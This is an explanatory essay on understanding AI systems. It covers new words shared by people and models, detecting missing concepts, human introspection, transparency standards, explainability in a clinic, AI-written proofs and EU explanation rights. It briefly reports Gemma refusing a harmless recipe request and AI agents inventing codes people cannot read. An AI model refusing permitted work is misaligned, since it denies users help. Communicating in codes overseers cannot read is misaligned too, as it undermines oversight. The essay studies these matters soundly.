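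### New words for people and models

Chess players can learn from positions because they already know how to study them. For other subjects, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need *neologisms*, new words that both can use. A word like "house" saves us from describing walls and a roof each time, and it combines with other words, as in "houseboat". A new word would also remind researchers to check whether a pattern they find matches a human idea. If they call a pattern that responds to happy and unhappy reviews "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it does.

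Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that existing words are enough. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but argue that such a description would be too clumsy to use. This shows only that new words would be convenient, which is weaker than their title's claim that understanding is impossible without them. They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts, arguing that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. However, a machine can do more than people while using concepts that people already have.

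Their method adds one invented word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents the word as a list of numbers, which starts out arbitrary or copied from an existing word. The researchers put the new word into ordinary requests and pair each request with a response they want and one they don't. Training then adjusts only the new word's numbers to make the wanted responses more probable. Because the model's other weights don't change, it behaves exactly as before when a user leaves the word out.

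Some of the words conveyed human ideas to the model, such as one that meant roughly "different from your earlier answers". Hewitt and colleagues tested it by asking Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance of finding the number within ten tries. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20 per cent. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

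Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained another word to mean whatever distinguished its highest-scoring answers from its lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an extremely *not* good one, it refused to give a recipe and talked about unsafe ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, so people had learned something about Gemma's standards from the word. The effect on the scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

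### Checking a model's definition

A model can also try to define the new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes giving a model a questionnaire about the kind of answer the word refers to. One word was trained on incorrect answers. Not every question about it drew a useful reply, but another model read all the replies and correctly concluded that the word meant giving wrong answers.

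To check a definition, researchers put it into a request in place of the new word and see whether the model behaves the same way. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, describes a word trained on very terse, one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which they took for a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a question about tiramisu, Gemma replied in a handful of one-word sentences. Asking for a single sentence did not produce the same clipped tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model.

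The post calls "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. It passed the check although it would tell a person almost nothing, so the check shows only that a definition works on the model. To show that people can learn from a definition, they would have to pass a test of their own, such as sorting new answers by whether they fit the word. They would probably do well in this case, because "terse" is an adequate description and people already understand that concept, even though they didn't understand the model's use of "lack".

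The researchers had also chosen the concepts in most of these experiments, such as brevity or wrongness. To learn a concept that humans lack, they would first need examples that only the model could sort, as with Gemma's scores. Hewitt and his collaborators do not yet know when a model can describe what it has learned, and suspect that this may be harder when particular words are weaker clues to the concept.

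Models may also develop codes that are not meant for people. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents that had to cooperate invented signals that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for success at their task. Such codes could be another place to look for unfamiliar concepts, although a code that people can't read can still express familiar ones.

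### Signs that a concept is missing

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell that one's concepts are incomplete, which would help both teachers and researchers. They imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but a traveller who descends into the Earth can get closer to both. Someone without the concept of depth cannot reconcile these observations.

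To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, A and B, with an unnamed direction X that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network's activations. They measure how similar each pair is, from −1 to 1, and call the three *frustrated* if

sign of s(A, B) ≠ sign of s(A, X) × s(B, X)

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 with each other, and X has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them. The product of X's two similarities is +0.2. Both distances shrink as X grows, so one would expect them to rise and fall together, but they do the opposite. The strength of this mismatch, or frustration, is the size of the product, 0.2. The method gives more weight to directions that affect the network's answer in borderline cases. Without that weighting, it could not reliably distinguish simulated flat worlds from round ones.

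Parisini and colleagues also trained models on 600 artificial data sets, requiring them to reach their answers through the known concepts alone. These models were less accurate when a hidden concept clashed with the known ones. An unrestricted network did equally well whether the hidden concept clashed or agreed with the known ones, so the clash had not made the task itself harder.

The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to recognise sarcasm in news headlines, where positive and negative feeling tend to exclude each other but both go with strong feeling. The second was to tell gulls from terns by their colour, shape and wing pattern. In each task, the researchers left out one of three concepts and then restored it. Frustration between the other two was higher when the third was missing, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks. This is only just below the usual threshold of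 0.05, and it comes from ten rounds of training on overlapping data.

The missing concepts in these tests were ordinary ones, such as the strength of a feeling, so nobody has yet used the method to discover a concept that was new to people. The method can point to a direction that doesn't fit, but someone still has to work out what the direction means. Frustration is also not a logical contradiction. The hours a person spends sleeping, working and relaxing form a frustrated trio because a day has only 24 hours, so each can go down when either of the others goes up. The method also misses any concept that fits with those we already have. In the simulated flat world, depth helped to locate things but did not affect the two distances, so its absence produced no conflict.

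### How far teaching can reach

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a student could learn, so they could not have found one that no one can learn. Their success shows that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned, but not how much they cannot. The 97.6 per cent of concepts that they discarded does not show this either, because it included concepts that were already familiar or too narrow to be useful.

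The student was also a version of AlphaZero, and a concept that is easy for a network of the same design may be impossible for a human, or the reverse. The only test of human learning was with the grandmasters, who made no progress on five of the 13 concepts. But they had limited time and four worked examples of each concept, and they could not play moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply, which Schut and colleagues suggest as a next step. The five failures are therefore weak evidence that humans could never learn those concepts.

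Schut's group chose world champions because they expected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn concepts just beyond it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described the range of things that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help, and both Schut's and Hewitt's groups apply this idea to machines. It implies that what people can learn depends on what they already know. A concept that nobody could learn today might become learnable once people had mastered several intermediate ones, much as the concept of an electron had to wait for other discoveries.

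To find evidence of a real limit, researchers would have to combine the two approaches. They would need a pattern like the imaginary pattern 512, with stable effects that remain after comparison with controls. They would then show people examples and ask them to predict new cases, without having to define the pattern. Humans might be unable to learn the concept if AI systems of several different designs quickly learned to predict the pattern from those examples, while people did no better than chance even with plenty of time, varied teaching and the best available background. If people got half the cases right, as the grandmasters nearly did, they would have partly learned it. No one has run such a test on a pattern that people had been unable to describe.

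## What people need an explanation for

A researcher may be able to detect a pattern in a network and switch it off without knowing what it means. How much this matters depends on what people need the explanation for. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change, while an engineer wants to know how the system will behave somewhere new. Neither could inspect a human loan officer's brain, but both would normally accept the officer's reasons. Some philosophers conclude from this that people demand too much explanation from machines.

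### How well people explain themselves

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out side by side, was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them. But Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

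Surgeons have treated some people's epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most people only the left half can speak. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, describes one of these patients. The left half of the patient's brain saw a picture of a bird's foot while the right half saw a snowstorm. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with the right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with the left hand. The half that could speak had not seen the snow, but the patient immediately explained that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

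People with intact brains may do something similar, as in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose a face from each of 15 pairs of photographs, and secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one three times. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting what they said afterwards. Their reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. Some of those reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman.

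In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and later asked them which pictures had been swapped. Participants often identified swaps they had not mentioned, and their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported them. Pupils might widen at something a person has not consciously noticed, so the later answers are better evidence. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiment suggested. But some participants gave reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made, so their stated reasons were no more reliable a guide to their choices than that experiment suggested.

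People report what influenced their choices more accurately when they weigh up options deliberately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants reported how much each feature had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate, so participants were probably not just working out their reasons from their own behaviour. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had relied on a single one.

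These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because the homes came with a list of features to consider, and nobody shopping for stockings thinks about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be right that she compared the stockings by touch, but wrong about why the last pair felt best. For a loan applicant, though, the hidden cause may matter most. An officer who sincerely reports weighing income and debts may still have been influenced by the applicant's accent.

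### One standard for people and machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. Their argument has three steps:

1. Human decisions are not very transparent, and AI decisions are about as transparent or can be made so.
2. If that much transparency is enough for people, it is enough for machines.
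3. So it is a mistake to demand more transparency from machines.

They do think machines should give explanations, but the kind people give one another. These explanations belong to Dennett's intentional stance and describe what the system took to be true and what it was trying to achieve. For example, a bank would tell a rejected loan applicant that their debts were too high for their income, without describing the architecture of its neural network.

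The public seems to want more explanation for decisions made by algorithms than for those made by humans. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that this is because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, part of the demand for explainable AI comes from overestimating how well we understand other people. Correcting this mistake might lead us to demand less explanation from machines, or just as easily to demand more from judges and doctors.

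In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way, so people have learned from long experience roughly what other people's hidden processes will lead to. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. An opaque program could therefore discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, while a prejudiced official's biases are usually familiar. Hill adds that we should be just as wary of humans who varied this much and changed this fast, so the same standard would apply to humans and machines. It would depend on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

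This reply is persuasive, but its strength depends on how unusual the system is. Some vision models judged a cat to be the odd one out beside a fox and a starfish because they relied on features that most people ignored, while other networks group things much as people do. Hill's worry is also about what systems will do, and transparency is only one way to find that out. People would become familiar with a system that stayed the same for twenty years and passed varied tests throughout, even if nobody could describe how it reached its answers.

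Another difference is that people can be held to the reasons they give. A manager who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less will have to justify the inconsistency. Giving a reason therefore commits the manager to acting on it, so the reason can become more accurate than it was at first. Grassi and colleagues cite work in which people's preferences changed after they had received an outcome they didn't choose. When a separate program writes explanations for a bank's network, those explanations don't change how the network makes decisions. If the program gives income as the reason when the network used the postcode, the network will go on using the postcode. A chatbot's stated reason can affect its later answers in the same conversation, because its earlier text is part of the model's input, but it doesn't commit the model to acting on that reason with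 the next customer.

The philosopher Vojko Strahovnik thinks that people and machines should meet the same standard, but that the sceptics set it too low. In a chapter of Strahovnik and Miklavčič's *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), he argues that much of what a person knows can influence a judgment without coming to mind at the time. Someone who gives reasons afterwards may therefore be spelling out considerations that did influence the judgment, rather than inventing them. He thinks an analyst explaining a bank's network has a similar choice. The analyst could feed it made-up applicants and find simple rules that fit its answers, which would resemble inventing reasons afterwards. Or the analyst could trace which of the network's last units triggered one another, which would be closer to spelling out its actual reasons. But the applicant could use those reasons only if people could put into words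 what the units respond to.

### What users can check and change

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, think that people in this debate often look for explanations in the wrong place. They start from the embodied view of cognition, on which understanding is a practical ability to deal with a situation. They consider a system explainable if it gives people something they can use to predict, check, change and contest its behaviour. They think exposing its internal states is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

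Their main example is a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff use a score with four yes-or-no questions, each of which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A patient with a score of 2 or more goes on the fast track. In the example, a nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG while the troponin result is still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient waits. When the result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient moves to the fast track. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if something else about the patient were different.

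| Patient | Sum | Score | Fast track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, abnormal ECG, troponin pending | 1.0 + 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Same patient, troponin raised | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Same results, aged 50 | 1.0 + 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Same results, over 65, clear non-cardiac cause | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 | 1.5 | No |

When a doctor asks why a patient is on the fast track, the nurse answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin was raised. Anyone can confirm that those two facts are enough and that the patient's age made no difference. If a colleague thinks the rule gives age too little weight, they can dispute the 0.5.

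The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. This is medically reasonable, but it gives the staff no specific prediction to test. When the nurse updates the troponin result, both the recommendation and the reasons change, and nobody can tell whether they changed as they should have.

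Pafla and colleagues limit their criticism to open-ended chat. They think a large model could be explainable in their sense if it showed intermediate results that users could edit and the edits had predictable effects. They also cite studies in which convincing but misleading explanations led people to abandon correct answers for wrong ones, so a fluent explanation can be worse than none.

In a second example, a waiting-room screen calls patients out of order, and an AI assistant explains that it is giving priority to people with stronger symptoms. Nobody is satisfied, and the queue breaks down. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket number 10 will follow. People sit down again. The clerk reveals nothing about the assistant's internal processes, but everyone now knows what to expect and can object if it doesn't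 happen.

Pafla and colleagues also doubt that looking inside a model shows us the model's own concepts. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method for tracing the steps behind an answer gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to group many internal features by hand under labels such as "Texas". Pafla and colleagues warn that people may impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries. The warning is fair, but interventions provide some protection. When researchers swapped the Texas pattern for another state's, the model's answer changed to match, which would be hard to explain if "Texas" existed only in the researchers' description.

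### Behaviour in new conditions

The account works well for the nurse, but less well for someone who has to predict what a system will do in conditions it hasn't been tested in. Suppose the clinic replaced its score with a neural network that had the same four switches, and in every test each switch changed the recommendation exactly as it had with the score. The nurse would have everything Pafla and colleagues ask for. But the network might also respond to faint marks left by the clinic's only ECG machine, and at a hospital with a different machine, the switches might stop working as expected.

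Engineers could discover this by testing the network with other machines, but only if they thought to do so. Examining the network's internal states might reveal the dependence earlier. The written score needs no such investigation because only its four terms can affect the result. It can be explained to the nurse and predicted by the engineer because the staff can see the rule that produces the decision. In a neural network, the rule the staff see can differ from the one that produces the decision.

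Pafla and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that methods for looking inside models can help experts audit and repair them, but not that these methods automatically give users an explanation. Hill's reply to the double-standard argument is also strongest when applied to the engineer's problem. A hospital that hires a doctor from another city can assume that the doctor won't judge chest pain by the brand of the equipment, but it has much less reason to assume this about a neural network.

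### Checking a proof without understanding it

Sometimes people can check an answer without knowing how a system reached it. If a system factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two numbers. In 2026 mathematicians faced this situation on a large scale.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers, roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed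 rules. If a proof passes, the theorem is true as stated in the code. A person still has to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about, but that is usually far less work than following the proof.

A nurse would welcome such a guarantee about a diagnosis, but many mathematicians were not satisfied, because they want a proof to do more than establish that a theorem is true. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration on AI companies' race to solve famous problems (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. A good proof shows why a theorem holds and often suggests what to try next, which a mathematician can't learn just from knowing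 that the code passed.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper at its 2027 meeting to have a video in which one of its authors explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rule, at least one person must be able to explain the result to others, but the rule doesn't forbid the use of AI or require an author to know how a model found a proof.

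The evidence suggests that these proofs are mainly new and very numerous, rather than products of an alien mind. They use notation that people invented and define each new term using older ones. Experts can also recognise what is original about them. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof of it. Since an expert could identify the construction as new within days and discuss it with colleagues, it is not beyond human concepts.

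A proof may still be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole, just as a child can follow a forced checkmate move by move without seeing why it works. Even a proof that everyone understands may not resemble the process that found it. Mathematicians have always left their failed attempts and lucky guesses out of published proofs. A model could find a proof by a route completely foreign to humans and then write it up in human terms. The proof would be just as good, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Most decisions about people can't be checked like a proof. No program can confirm that a loan refusal was correct, so the applicant has to ask how the bank reached it.

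### What European law requires

Courts dealt with that question in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused someone a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer and the credit agency disagreed about what this meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

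The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

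This ruling is close to the position of Pafla and colleagues, since a customer who knows which change would have altered the result has something to check and contest. But the word "actually" means that a plausible reason is not enough. A bank that used postcodes could not satisfy the court by citing income, even if income would have been a sensible reason to refuse. The customer therefore has a right to an explanation that is both understandable and accurate about how the decision was made.

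Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit. People can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but it does not have to describe the network's internal states.

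Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the delay would include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on that classification.

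### Whether a human account can be faithful to a foreign route

An explanation in human terms is faithful if what it claims about a process is true, even if no human would use that process. The small networks that do clock arithmetic by rotation are the clearest example. Nobody adds 7 and 8 by combining cosines, but people can describe how the networks do it, predict what removing one of the dials will do, and confirm the prediction.

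An explanation does not have to be complete either. One that leaves out the rotation may be enough for someone who wants to know why the answer was 3, but not for someone who wants to know why the network performs poorly when two of its dials fail. An explanation must be true, though, and "The network added the numbers and subtracted 12" is false, even though it is just as easy to understand. The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce must also be true, however fluent they are.

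A decision is hard to explain when it depends on a concept people lack. Suppose a bank's network refuses loans partly because of a pattern that nobody can describe exactly, but that agrees with "irregular income" in 90 cases out of 100. If the bank always gives irregular income as the reason, it will mislead ten of those hundred applicants. Some of them may spend a year making their income steadier and then be refused again. The bank could instead tell them that the decision depended on a pattern it can detect but cannot describe, and that the network would have approved the loan without it. That would be true, but it would not tell the applicants what to do.

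The bank could try to teach people the concept, as researchers have tried to do with chess grandmasters, but few applicants would have time to learn it. It might instead find changes that would reverse each decision, such as paying off a certain debt, and give each applicant a list of them. Applicants could act on the list even though the pattern remained unexplained, and it might satisfy the court's suggestion about different data. The list would not help an engineer who needed to know how the pattern would respond to applicants unlike any the bank had seen. If the bank could not find such changes, it would have to either give reasons that are sometimes false or stop using the pattern to decide who gets a loan.
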